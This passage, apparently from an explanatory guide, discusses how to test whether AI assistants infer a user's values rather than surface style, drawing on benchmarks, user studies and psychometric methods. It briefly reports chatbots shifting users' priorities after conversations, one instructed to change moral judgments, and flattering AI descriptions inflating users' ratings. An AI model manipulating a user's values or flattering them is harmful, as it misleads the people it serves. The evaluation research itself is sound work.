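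Reasoning made the results worse, perhaps because the models' explanations often mentioned the surface features. But the prompt asked for only 50 words of explanation, so this is weak evidence about models that reason at length before answering.

### Checks on people and models

Ashkinaze and colleagues also checked that their options expressed the intended values. In one experiment, 20 participants learned which of two values a user preferred and then predicted which tool the user would pick. They chose the tool with that value in 91% of 200 trials. In another, participants learned which value and surface feature each tool combined and had to work out which tool was which. They were right in 98% of 210 trials.

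The 91% is better evidence than the 98%, because it comes from participants who knew only the value. The participants behind the 98% could succeed by looking only for the surface feature. For example, anyone who knows that one tool avoids harm and gives frequent feedback can find it by looking for frequent feedback. The 91% also suggests a realistic maximum for the benchmark, since even a model that knew the user's value would probably not predict the value-based option every time.

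Language models scored 95% and 99% on the same two tests, about as well as people, so they can recognise a value in an option if the prompt names it. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to infer which value explains a pattern of choices.

That may be right, but a model might instead infer the value correctly from a record and still give the surface feature more weight when the two conflict. In the test where models were given only the user's value, nothing suggested that the user also cared about feedback. Removing the surface feature from the examples would be a more direct test. If the model then predicted the value-based option, we would know that it could infer the value.

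### Whether following the surface feature is a mistake

As with Ana's two drafts, the user's choices fit both explanations equally well, however many examples the record contains. The user might really care about frequent feedback and be indifferent between avoiding harm and correcting errors, and a model that predicts this doesn't contradict anything in the record. The 30% figure shows that models lean towards the surface features, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to do so.

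We also don't know how often people would follow the value, because none of the benchmark's human experiments gave participants the record and asked them to predict a crossed choice. People might also follow it 30% of the time, in which case the models would just share a human tendency. But if people followed it 70% of the time, the models would be missing something that most people notice.

Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the value-based option isn't always the reasonable prediction. They describe a perfect correlation between value and feature as a worst case, but chose it because it forces a model to favour one or the other, whereas the partial correlations in real records would give ambiguous results. They suggest that differences between models, or changes over time, may be more useful than the raw rate of value-based choices. They also note that the models chose the value-based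 option well below 50% of the time even when told to follow the user's values.

This last reply is the most convincing, because the instruction makes clear which kind of preference to follow. It still depends on the models and the researchers agreeing about what counts as a value. Raters mostly agreed that the features were shallow, but a user who always wants frequent feedback might value being kept informed.

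The wording of the options can also blur the values. In the law firm example, the tool meant to represent correcting past errors looks for "potential communication errors" and resolves them. That sounds a lot like avoiding harm, so a model that has learned to value avoiding harm may still pick this tool.

Whether a model follows the value also seems to depend on the question. On average, two models gave the same answer 74% of the time. If each had followed the value on a random 30% of questions, they would have agreed only about 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²). Most models must therefore be more likely to follow the value on some questions than on others, partly because of which value is involved. Models followed tradition in 51% of cases and universalism in 42%, and were least likely to follow honesty and self-improvement.

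Following the surface feature can be a bad default even if it isn't a mistake. Suppose Ana's assistant wrongly assumes that family matters more to her than tone. She gets a stiff message that keeps her Sunday free, and she can reword it in a few seconds. If the assistant wrongly assumes that tone matters more, it may give up her Sunday. An assistant that can't tell which matters more to her should ask, but the benchmark accepted only "Option A" or "Option B".

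Recording a person's reasons can remove the ambiguity in their choices. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) trains reward models on preferences that come with short reasons, such as "avoids collisions". The models learn to score behaviour by features related to the reason and to give less weight to everything else. They were up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives when conditions changed. An evaluator can adapt this by adding "because my parents are expecting me" to a few of Ana's choices. If a model still follows the tone of the drafts, that is much harder to justify, because the record now includes her reason.

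### Other features and newer models

Models don't always favour the shallower feature. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave GPT-3 models examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. The models strongly tended to follow a text's sentiment rather than shallow features such as its punctuation. Frequent feedback, one of the shallow features Ashkinaze and colleagues used, is far more meaningful than punctuation, so their 30% result may depend heavily on which features they chose. Most of those features are traits of AI tools rather than of anybody's writing, so the benchmark is only indirect evidence about whether a model would put Ana's jokes above her parents.

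The nine models date from 2024 and 2025, and there don't seem to be published results for 2026 models. Newer models are much better at many kinds of reasoning, so they may also be better at inferring values, but larger models had no advantage on the benchmark, which is a reason not to assume this. The benchmark also tests only models that read the examples in a prompt, and Ashkinaze and colleagues leave fine-tuned models to future work. Finding out what Ana's assistant does with crossed choices therefore requires testing that assistant.

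### Rewriting the record in another style

A crossed choice changes the options. An evaluator can also change the record and see whether the predictions change with it.

One way is to rewrite the record in another style but keep every decision and reason. "Nope, Dad's knee, hospital at nine" becomes "I am unable to come, as my father has a hospital appointment for his knee at nine." The model's predictions about Ana's decisions should stay the same, but the messages it writes for her should become more formal. Park and colleagues did something similar when they turned interviews into bullet points, which barely reduced their twins' accuracy.

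A careless rewrite can remove too much. In *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, Arefin and Hammad (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrase tweets by 250 people, using each person's earlier tweets as a guide. Language model judges preferred the paraphrases to the real tweets 49.7% of the time, so the imitations were about as convincing as the originals. After the researchers rewrote the earlier tweets in neutral language, the judges preferred the paraphrases only 13.0% of the time, even though they considered 94.8% of the meaning preserved.

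The rewriting instructions removed family circumstances, locations and cultural references as well as style, so the result doesn't show that the model relied almost entirely on style. The same instructions would delete every mention of Ana's parents from her messages, and a model that had learned her values would then fail as badly as one that had copied her jokes.

Rewrites can add information, too. *PersonaFactory* restyles requests to chatbots, and human annotators examined 25 rewritten messages that a judge had flagged for added content. Most contained additions, such as extra context or a question that the original had only implied, but 23 kept the core request. Even a sensible addition can be a problem in a test of values. If "can't, family thing" becomes "I can't, because my family comes first", the rewrite reveals the value that the model had to infer.

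### Reversing the values and keeping the style

The opposite change keeps Ana's jokes and reverses her priorities. In the new record, she takes the Sunday shifts and the jobs in other cities, and is just as funny about them. A model that has learned values from the record should predict that she puts work first, but its messages should sound the same.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, ran a cruder version of this test on small reward models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, that read a user's past comparisons in the prompt. They swapped the labels on the chosen and rejected responses without changing the text, so the record described someone with the opposite preferences. Only 14% of the previously correct predictions changed.

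The models did use the examples. On one dataset, including them raised a model's accuracy during training from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models used other cues, such as which questions the user had asked. These cues were of little use on new comparisons, where the same model was right only 53% of the time.

Wang and colleagues then tested a method that updates some of the model's parameters using the labelled comparisons. With this method, 78% of the predictions changed after the swap, but the mathematics partly guarantees a high figure. Let m be the difference between the scores of two responses before the update, and d the amount that the update adds. The original record gives m + d and the swapped record gives exactly m − d, so the prediction changes whenever d is larger than m in absolute value. The 78% is therefore how often the record outweighs the model's default,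 whatever the model has learned from the record.

Swapping the "picked" and "rejected" labels can't separate values from style, because it reverses both. If Ana picked jokey family drafts and rejected formal work drafts, the swap produces someone who prefers formality as well as work. A model that had learned only her taste in jokes would change its predictions too. Instead, the evaluator has to write new decisions in the old style.

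The new record also shouldn't state the new priority, since models respond readily to stated preferences. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* reversed the preferences in users' profiles, and 94.8% of responses switched to the opposite view. The researchers had picked questions on which models were already giving users the answers they wanted, so the figure would probably be lower for ordinary questions. Still, a model that responds to "Ana puts work first" may miss the same priority when only her choices show it.

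### Answers that shouldn't change

A reversal test needs some questions unrelated to the reversed value. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, changed only a simulated user's attitude to risk, then asked about unrelated matters, such as whether the user would prefer a bright orange phone case or a dull grey one. They counted a shift when the probability of choosing an option differed by more than 0.15 between the two descriptions of the user.

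In a test of five open-weight models on 477 invented scenarios, the shifts nearly disappeared when the description gave the user a definite preference in the unrelated matter. But when the description said that the user had no preference, shifts remained in 38% to 76% of scenarios, depending on the model. Many choices shifted even though the models could correctly report this lack of preference.

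A model that reads about an ambitious Ana might predict that she drinks espresso and wears suits. Some of these guesses could be reasonable, because traits often go together in real people. But if the record shows that she drinks tea, reversing her priorities shouldn't change the model's prediction about tea. The evaluator also needs questions whose answers should change when her priorities change, because a model that ignored the record would give the same answers either way.

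### Moving to a new domain

An evaluator can also ask about a part of life where the old surface cues are missing. If Ana's record consists of messages about work, the evaluator might ask whether she would rent a flat with a gym or one with a spare room for her parents. Because the options are flats rather than drafts, tone can't influence the prediction.

Some information about people carries over between domains. In *HugAgent* (2025), GPT-4o predicted people's answers best with information from the same domain, less well with information from another domain, and worst with none. This order held in all 20 runs, but these were five runs for each of only four people, which is much less evidence than 20 people would provide. *PrivacyReasoner* (2026) built profiles from people's comments about AI and reports strong results when predicting privacy concerns about e-commerce and healthcare, using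 50 comments for each.

Preferences that aren't values, such as a favourite brand, can also carry over to a new domain. In *MemoryCD* (2026), GPT-5's average error in predicting ratings of home and kitchen products fell from 0.43 to 0.30 when it also had the user's history with electronics. The same users' history with books barely helped. A habit of giving high ratings probably doesn't explain the improvement, because it should appear in the book ratings too. *MemoryCD* attributes the gain to features that electronics and kitchen products share, such as brand and durability.

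*PACIFIC* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions after showing them a user's preferences from other domains. These preferences reflected either the same personality trait as the question or a mixture of traits. The matching preferences helped more, although neither set answered the question directly. An evaluator could adapt this control for Ana by giving the model either her decisions about family or an equal number about something else, then asking about the flats.

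A wrong prediction in a new domain is hard to interpret if the model can't predict decisions in the old one. In *JARVIS-Bench* (2026), which uses real people's daily activities, versions of GPT-5 correctly answered roughly 37% to 50% of questions about an area of life when they had events from that area, and 27% to 42% when they had no record. An evaluator should first check that the model can predict Ana's decisions about work. Otherwise, a wrong answer about the flats might only mean that the record contains too little information.

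### A small probe for Ana

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether Ana's assistant has learned that she puts her parents before work. In her record, the family drafts are jokey and the work drafts are formal. The evaluator writes a set of new situations, with two versions of each. In this one, her boss offers her a place on a Saturday course that falls on her mother's birthday:

| Version | Family draft | Work draft |
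|---|---|---|
| Crossed | "I am unable to attend, as it is my mother's birthday." | "Count me in! Mum can save me some birthday cake." |
| Aligned | "No can do! It's Mum's birthday and there's cake." | "I would be pleased to attend, although it is my mother's birthday." |

Ana picks a draft in each version before the evaluator runs the model. We have stipulated that she cares about her parents, but a real person might well pick the jokey work draft, and a model would then be right to predict it.

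The evaluator then runs the model with three records: the original, one in which both kinds of draft are in the same plain style, and one that keeps the jokes but reverses her priorities. The style-copying and learned-values models should make these predictions:

| Record | Crossed version, style-copying | Crossed version, learned values | Aligned version, style-copying | Aligned version, learned values |
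|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Work | Family | Family | Family |
| Plain style | No clear preference | Family | No clear preference | Family |
| Values reversed | Work | Work | Family | Work |

With the reversed record, the crossed version no longer distinguishes the two models, because the jokey work draft now matches both the style and the value in the record. The aligned version does distinguish them, so the evaluator needs both versions.

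The plain record helps explain a failure. If the assistant follows tone with the original record but predicts the family draft with the plain one, it can infer Ana's priority but gives it too little weight. If it has no clear preference with the plain record, it probably hasn't inferred the priority.

The typical-answers model makes the same predictions whichever record it is given. If most people would go to the birthday, it makes the same prediction as the learned-values model until the evaluator reverses Ana's values.

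### How many crossed choices to use

If a model has no tendency either way, it will follow the value in about 50% of crossed choices. Suppose its true rate is 70%. The evaluator wants a good chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call power. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, the number of choices needed is approximately:

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

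Here p₀ is 0.5 and p₁ is 0.7. The top of the fraction is 0.98 + 0.385, or 1.365. Dividing by 0.2 gives 6.82, and squaring that gives 46.6, so the evaluator needs about 47 crossed choices.

| True rate of following the value | Crossed choices needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

The same 47 choices would also be enough to detect a tendency towards style if the model followed the value 30% of the time, the average in the Deep Value Benchmark. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed, since an exact test takes 49 choices to reach 80% power. With 47, the model would have to follow the value at least 31 times for the result to be statistically significant. Even then, the estimate of the rate would be rough. If the model followed the value in 33 of 47 choices, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to 81%.

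These calculations assume that the choices are independent. Forty-seven versions of the same job offer would mostly show how the model responds to that offer. If 12 situations had four versions each, and results for versions of the same situation had a correlation of 0.5, the 48 choices would be worth only about 48 / (1 + 3 × 0.5), or 19, independent ones. The evaluator should write 47 different situations and count the crossed and aligned versions separately.

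Comparing two records takes more choices, because both results are uncertain. To distinguish a rate of 70% with one record from 50% with another, the evaluator needs about 93 choices per record if each record is tested on different questions. Using the same questions for both usually reduces this number.

### Problems with the questions

The drafts may differ in more than tone and priority. Formal drafts tend to be longer, and refusals are more likely to include an apology. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) checks for such differences by training simple classifiers to tell preferred responses from rejected ones using only function words, or only features such as length and punctuation. An evaluator can do the same with the family and work drafts, pooling both versions of every situation. If a classifier can identify the family drafts from their length alone, the model could also identify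 them that way.

A detail can affect a model's choice even when the prompt describes it as irrelevant. Ren and colleagues asked five models to choose between a stable and a volatile investment fund, and told them that the brochures' colours were random. On average, making the user risk-seeking raised the probability of choosing the volatile fund by 95 percentage points when that fund had the brighter brochure, but by only 70 points when the stable fund did. The models differed widely, and two of the five showed little or no effect of brochure colour.

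If the evaluator tests many people, the pairing of style and values should vary from person to person. Otherwise a model could do well by assuming that warm, funny people put family first. Spohn and colleagues randomised their simulated users' preferences for the same reason.

Some situations are poor tests of the value. If Ana needs the course to keep her job, and her wages pay for her father's care, going on the course could be the choice that puts family first. The evaluator can tell a few people about her priority and ask them which draft she would pick, as in the check where participants agreed 91% of the time. The evaluator should rewrite or drop any situation they disagree about.

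Invented situations can also present a conflict too neatly. Real messages rarely mention a parent's birthday and a career opportunity in the same sentence, and a model may detect that the question is a test of priorities. Evaluators can reduce this problem by basing the situations on messages they have kept out of the record.

Ana's answers are also hypothetical, and it's easy to turn down an imaginary course. Her assistant could collect better evidence by choosing the tone of each real draft at random. Among pairs with one jokey draft and one formal draft, about half would be crossed, and Ana's choice of which to send would have real consequences for her.

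## Asking the person

Ana's choice between two drafts shows which one she would rather send, but it doesn't show whether she is happy with the priority behind it. To find that out, the evaluator has to ask her. Suppose a model has read her messages and written a profile of her. She could answer three questions about each statement in it:

| Statement in the profile | Is it true? | Is it important to her? | Does she endorse it? |
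|---|---|---|---|
| She puts her parents before her career | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She replies in about five words | Yes | No | She has no view |
| She gives in to avoid arguments | Yes | Yes, it affects many of her decisions | No, she wishes she didn't |
| She distrusts large companies | No | – | – |

A friend who knew Ana well could fill in most of the "true" column, but hired raters, like those in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, could only guess at the other two columns. Those columns matter because an assistant that acted on every true statement would help Ana give in to her boss even faster.

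Asking Ana why she made a particular choice is less reliable. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment in which people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and they cited differences between the stockings instead. Ana could be just as wrong about why she turned down a particular job. But her considered answer is the best evidence of whether she wants to put her parents first.

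### Simulated users and real users

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, tested MyScholarQA, a system that writes personalized reports on scientific literature, with simulated users and then with real ones. A researcher picks some papers, and a language model infers a profile of what the researcher knows, how they work and write, whom they write for and what positions they hold. When the researcher asks a question, the system suggests ways to tailor the report, then writes it using the suggestions the researcher accepts.

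Each simulated user was a set of papers by the same first author, paired with a research question. Language model judges found that, with the best model, 97.1% of the statements in the profiles were consistent with the papers they cited. Given a user's profile, the judges preferred tailored suggestions to generic ones 91% to 95% of the time. They scored the reports higher than those of five other systems on three of five measures.

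In an early trial, however, five computer science students liked tailored and generic suggestions about equally. The judges' preference shows that the tailored suggestions fitted the profiles, but people don't necessarily want everything that fits their profile.

The researchers then interviewed 21 computer scientists who already used similar tools. Each brought five papers and three questions, and spent 90 minutes thinking aloud while reviewing the system's work. Participants were satisfied in 73% of cases. One of the researchers read all 1,044 judgments and labelled the reasons for dissatisfaction, and another checked 60 of them and agreed with 90%. They found nine common kinds of error:

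| Output | Error | Share of problems with that output |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Terms or details that don't fit the user's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | A claim about the user that fits only some of the papers | 17.9% |
| Profile | A convention that everyone in the field follows | 12.8% |
| Profile | A false contrast ("you are X, not Y") | 12.2% |
| Suggestion | Too narrow | 43.8% |
| Suggestion | Strays from the question | 23.6% |
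| Report | Too vague | 38.0% |
| Report | Wrong style or format | 25.3% |
| Report | Ignores part of an accepted suggestion | 22.8% |

The automatic measures had missed all nine. A less common complaint is more relevant to values. About 8% of the problems with profiles were statements that were true of the user's papers but concerned something the user didn't care about. Checking the profile more carefully against the papers wouldn't have caught these, because the papers supported them.

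Balepur and colleagues also tested whether judges with better instructions could have found the errors. For each output that a user disliked, they added two that the same user liked. Four language models received the information the user had seen, a description of the possible error and six examples, then predicted the user's reaction. None did significantly better than always answering "liked", which is right two thirds of the time. The judges may still have had some ability to predict reactions, because some errors had only about 50 examples, and with so few, a judge would have to be right about 80% of the time for the difference to be significant. But even if they were slightly better than a constant guess, that wouldn't be good enough to replace asking the user.

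Few researchers ask the person. The same team reviewed 31 papers on personalization from the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a major venue for research on language models, and only two included tests with real users. The search covered only papers with "personalized" or "personalization" in the title, so the exact share is uncertain.

The 73% is harder to interpret than the errors, because no participant saw somebody else's profile. Another computer scientist's profile might also have satisfied them much of the time. The ratings also partly reflect trust in the system. In 13.5% of the problems with suggestions, users doubted that the system could carry out the suggestion, and one participant avoided complex suggestions until the system had handled simple ones well. The interviews were about research interests, which people may find easier to judge than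 their values.

### What a rating mixes together

If Ana rates how well some advice reflects her values, she may give it a high score because it is clear, sounds like her or compliments her. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not ask users for this rating because personalization can also change other qualities of a response. They compared the responses with a questionnaire profile instead. Their concern was reasonable, since participants in a separate check rated the reasoning in unpersonalized advice at 4.10 out of 5 and the reasoning in the most closely matched advice at 3.88. Users might have given a lower score to advice that suited their values because the argument was weaker.

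A questionnaire is also a self-report, but people can complete it before seeing the model's output, which keeps the output from influencing their answers. However, it can't show whether a person would accept a particular way of acting on a value. Suppose a model advises Ana to take a job in another city and move her parents into an excellent care home nearby. A rater might score this advice highly for caring, which matches Ana's questionnaire profile, but Ana would be appalled. The evaluator therefore needs her reaction to the advice as well as her profile, and must control for other influences on that reaction.

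Yun and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how difficult this is. Twenty people chatted with a chatbot for about a month and completed the 57-item values questionnaire. A model then answered five questions as each person would, such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society. It produced four versions of each answer, and participants rated how much each was "like me" without knowing how the model had produced it. In the table, 0% means that everyone chose the lowest rating and 100% that everyone chose the highest:

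| What the answer was based on | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The person's chats | 77% |
| The person's questionnaire scores | 73% |
| Random values | 51% |
| Views opposite to the person's | 35% |

The difference between 77% and 35% may reflect style as well as people's recognition of their own values. The researchers deliberately combined opinion and style in a single rating, because people in pilot tests judged both at once. In one published example, the answer based on the person's chats is casual, while the opposite answer contains the phrase "I would posit", so the participant could have rejected it for its tone.

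The comparison between questionnaire scores and random values is more informative. Neither version drew on the person's chats, so neither could copy their style, yet the ratings differed by 22 points. People were probably responding to the values, but perhaps only to fairly ordinary ones, because a random profile can put power over others first, which few people do. The experiment didn't include a typical person's profile, which might have scored almost as well as the participant's own.

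Some participants also gave the random answers middling scores because they were pleasant and general enough to suit almost anybody.

### Vague descriptions that seem personal

In 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and then handed each of them a description supposedly based on their answers. Every student got the same description, made up of statements that apply to most people, such as that they are sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved. On average, the students rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect.

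People react similarly to descriptions from AI, especially flattering ones. In an experiment in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), participants received predictions about themselves and judged them more valid, personalized, reliable and useful when they were positive. The predictions were fictitious, so greater accuracy can't explain the higher ratings.

*Divination by Prompt* (2026) examines some more natural examples, posts on Chinese social media about fortune-telling with chatbots. Many users describe DeepSeek's readings as highly accurate. The paper attributes this largely to the Barnum effect and to selective memory. Users remember a correct detail, such as a change of school in childhood, and forget or explain away the mistakes. They are also more likely to post about an impressive reading than a dull one, so the posts exaggerate how often people are impressed.

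Such readings can affect decisions as well as ratings. In interviews for *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026), people connected vague predictions to their own experiences and treated the predictions as guidance. One person put off resigning because the reading matched worries they already had. The readings influenced people mostly by reinforcing what they were already inclined to do.

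A values profile can easily contain statements that people with different values would all accept. Ana would probably agree that she cares deeply about the people close to her but sometimes worries about neglecting her own ambitions. Ben, who takes every better-paid job he is offered, probably would too. One student in the early trial of MyScholarQA felt that the profile captured "exactly what I have in mind but haven't expressed". The profile may have done that, but people also say such things about horoscopes.

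People do notice some generic statements. MyScholarQA's users objected when a profile presented a convention of their field, such as listing contributions in a paper, as a personal trait. Researchers know that their colleagues do this too, but Ana has much less idea how many people would put their parents before a promotion.

The evaluator can check how specific a profile is to one person by asking other people whether its statements apply to them. Suppose Ana accepts 85% of the statements in her profile, and people of her background accept 75% of the same statements about themselves. Her high acceptance rate would then mostly reflect how general the statements are. The evaluator could drop the statements that nearly everybody accepts and look at her answers to the rest.

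### Recognising one's own style and choices

Asking people whether a text sounds like them may not precisely measure even style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people produce texts for which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apology letters. They wrote some texts alone and edited AI drafts of others. Measured with LUAR, the authorship measure, the drafts became more like the participants' own writing after editing but were still closer to AI text than to that writing. Participants nevertheless thought the edited drafts represented their style as well as the texts they had written alone.

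LUAR may be too sensitive to traces of machine writing. Participants had also supplied the details for each draft and spent at least two minutes editing it, which could have made the result feel like their own. So the experiment shows that people's ratings can differ from a measurement of their style, but not that they can't recognise it.

No published experiment seems to directly test whether people think advice fits their values better when it is written in their own style. An evaluator could test this with Ana by writing several pieces of advice in both a plain style and her own jokey style. She would rate how well one version of each piece fits her values, then rate the other version a few weeks later. If she rates the jokey versions higher, the difference is the effect of style.

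People can also fail to notice that a choice isn't theirs. Wu asked 50 people to compare pairs of chatbot responses and explain which they preferred. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected and described it as their choice. Participants didn't report the swap in 91% of these 200 cases. One participant had picked a response about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected one as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

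These participants had little reason to care about the responses and couldn't see the pair side by side when they explained their choice. Some may have noticed a swap without reporting it. People seem to be better at spotting changes to their own moral attitudes, but in earlier experiments that Wu cites, they still caught only a third to a half of the reversals as they happened, and some defended the reversed position. So if an evaluator shows Ana a profile and tells her it is hers, her agreement is weak evidence that it is correct.

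### Asking after a conversation

Talking to a model can also change the answers that the evaluator wants to use as a standard. Rahman and colleagues found that people's answers temporarily shifted 0.31 to 0.43 points toward personal interests after they discussed a dilemma with a chatbot. Participants gave advice on three dilemmas and answered a different third of the values questionnaire after each. For the second dilemma only, three quarters of the participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while a control group read a fixed text.

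Before the conversations, all the groups gave social values slightly more weight than personal interests, by 0.29 to 0.47 points on average. The shift was about as large as this difference, and immediately after the conversations, the groups that had talked to a chatbot gave personal interests more weight. Most of the change came from values such as achievement and power. Participants' uncentred ratings of concern for others barely fell. After such a conversation, Ana might care about her parents as much as before, but her career might temporarily come closer to them in importance.

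Suppose a model correctly infers a person's usual priorities, then discusses a job offer with her. If she completes a questionnaire about her priorities straight afterwards, the discussion may have shifted her answers away from the model's prediction, and the evaluator would count a correct inference as a mistake.

A person may also accept a wrong prediction after reading the explanation for it. One participant in Yun and colleagues' study had rated living in a secure and stable country at 5 out of 6. The model predicted a 2, with the explanation that he didn't really think about the subject. After reading this, he agreed. Perhaps the prediction reflected something about him that he had missed, but it was based mostly on the subject never coming up in his chats. An evaluator who asked him only after he had read the explanation would have recorded a successful prediction.

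Participants' opinions of the chatbot don't show whose answers have shifted. In Rahman and colleagues' data, seven ratings, including likeability, intelligence and trust, together explained only 7.5% of the variation in how far people's priorities moved, which was not statistically significant. A sample of 150 people is too small to rule out a weak relationship, but the evaluator couldn't use these ratings to decide whose answers to exclude.

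Waiting should help, since the difference from the control group had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which took people about six minutes. But the chatbots in this experiment were instructed not to recommend anything. Rahman and colleagues cite another study in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgments had effects that lasted two weeks. An assistant that argues for its advice might have a similar effect, so measuring Ana's values beforehand is safer than relying on a delay. The conversation groups spent almost four minutes longer on the second dilemma than the control group, so the extra time to think may explain part of the shift.

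### A study that separates values from style

In a sound study of Ana's assistant, she would complete the values questionnaire and answer a set of new dilemmas before seeing anything the assistant has written about her. For each dilemma, she would give her decision, her main reason and how sure she is. HumanLM's participants also wrote their own replies first, but they could still have preferred a model's reply for its style.

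The evaluator would then prepare four pieces of advice on each dilemma:

- advice from the assistant using Ana's record
- advice from the assistant using the record of someone like Ben, who has a similar background but different priorities
- advice from the assistant using a typical profile for people of her background
- Ana's own earlier decision and reason, written as advice

A model or a person would rewrite all four versions in the same neutral style and at about the same length. People who don't know where each version came from should check that the rewriting kept every decision and reason, and that no version contains extra compliments. The evaluator also has to remove personal facts, because if Ben's version mentions his sister and Ana doesn't have one, she will know it isn't about her. Ben also has to agree to the use of his record.

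Ana would rate the unlabeled versions in random order, preferably some weeks after her original answers so that she doesn't remember them. The evaluator should ask separately whether she would follow the advice, whether she cares about the reason, and whether the text is well written. If the evaluator also wants her opinion of the assistant's explanations, Ana should read them only after giving these ratings.

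Here are invented averages for two assistants, from many participants who rated how much they cared about the reason, from 1 to 6:

| Source of the advice | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own earlier answer | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| The participant's record | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| A typical profile | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Another person's record | 4.4 | 3.0 |

Both assistants score 4.6 with the right record, so an ordinary satisfaction survey would rank them equally. But assistant A scores almost as well with somebody else's record, so people apparently like its advice for reasons that have little to do with them. Assistant B's ratings depend much more on whose record it has. The rating participants give their own earlier answers is a realistic maximum, since people don't always fully agree with what they wrote a few weeks ago. Assistant A closes 14% (0.1/0.7) of the gap between its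 score with the typical profile and this maximum, and assistant B closes 54% (0.7/1.3).

The same approach works for profiles. Each participant reads two unlabelled profiles, their own and another person's, and picks the one that describes them better. Guessing would be right half the time, so with 40 participants, at least 27 must pick their own for the result to be statistically significant. The other person should again have a similar background, or participants could choose correctly just by recognising their own age or occupation.

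The evaluator should repeat some of the questions a few weeks later, with the versions in a different order, and treat any view that changes as undecided. The delay also gives the person time to think about a priority she had never put into words.

Ratings can't show whether Ana would act on the advice or benefit from it. Balepur and colleagues point out that users have to predict how useful a system will be, and recommend studies that follow them for longer. With her permission, the evaluator could record some of her decisions over several months and ask later whether she stands by them. If Ana works on a bank holiday, misses lunch with her parents and regrets it, she might have preferred an assistant that reminded her about lunch.

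## Combining the measures into one verdict

Suppose 60 people each have an assistant with access to their messages. For each assistant, an LLM judge rates its replies, an evaluator compares its predictions with the person's choices, and the person rates its advice. An assistant that does well on all three measures may have learned its user's values, or it may just write good advice, which could raise all three scores.

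Psychologists have long had the same problem with personality tests. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the correlations.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Every score reflects the method as well as the trait. A child's rating of a classmate's honesty, for example, may partly reflect how much the child likes the classmate. Campbell and Fiske therefore set four requirements:

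- Different methods of measuring the same trait should clearly agree.
- They should agree more than two measures that have neither trait nor method in common.
- They should agree more than measures of different traits taken by the same method.
- The traits should show the same pattern of relationships whichever method the researcher uses.

Real tests often fail. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another and took a word-association test. Ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy scores on the test. The test was unreliable, so even a perfect match between the underlying traits would have given a correlation of only about 0.48. The test's unreliability still leaves most of the disagreement unexplained, and the children were probably rating their general impression of each classmate.

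For the assistants, the two "traits" are how well an assistant has captured its user's style and how well it has captured their values. The judge rates these separately. The choices come in pairs of drafts that differ only in tone or only in priority. The users rate how much the writing sounds like them and, for advice in a neutral style, how much they care about the reason. Here are invented correlations across the 60 people:

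| | Judge: style | Judge: values | Choices: style | Choices: values | User: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: values | 0.35 | | | | |
| Choices: style | 0.55 | 0.15 | | | |
| Choices: values | 0.11 | **0.50** | 0.10 | | |
| User: style | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.14 | |
| User: values | 0.20 | **0.55** | 0.14 | **0.52** | 0.30 |

The three measures of values agree, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.55 (in bold). The judge's ratings of style and values correlate at only 0.35, and measures that share neither trait nor method correlate at 0.20 at most. This pattern supports the claim that the value scores measure something other than style.

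Now suppose that only the correlations involving the judge's value ratings are different:

| Correlation of the judge's value ratings with | Supports value learning | Judge's ratings track each other |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's style ratings | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Values, from choices | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Values, from users | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Style, from choices | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Style, from users | 0.18 | 0.50 |

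In the right-hand column, the judge's value ratings predict the style scores from choices and users much better than they predict the value scores, so the judge is apparently rating style twice. The evaluator should drop the judge's value ratings but can keep the other two measures of values, which still agree with each other at 0.52.

People's ratings also need to be checked for a halo effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, one of the two human raters showed one at least as strong as any LLM judge's.

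### How far to trust the pattern

A sample of 60 people gives only a rough estimate of a correlation. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.50 runs from about 0.28 to 0.67, and with 200 people it would still run from about 0.39 to 0.60.

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) used a stricter rule than Campbell and Fiske's. The correlation between two measures of a trait had to exceed their correlations with other traits by more than 0.40 on average. The value scores in the first matrix would narrowly fail, with differences of 0.36 to 0.38. But noise shrinks these differences, so a fixed threshold can reject measures that are valid but noisy.

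Two traits are also too few for a real study, because the fourth requirement concerns the pattern of relationships between traits, and two traits have only one relationship. The evaluator could replace "values" with separate scores for benevolence, security and achievement.

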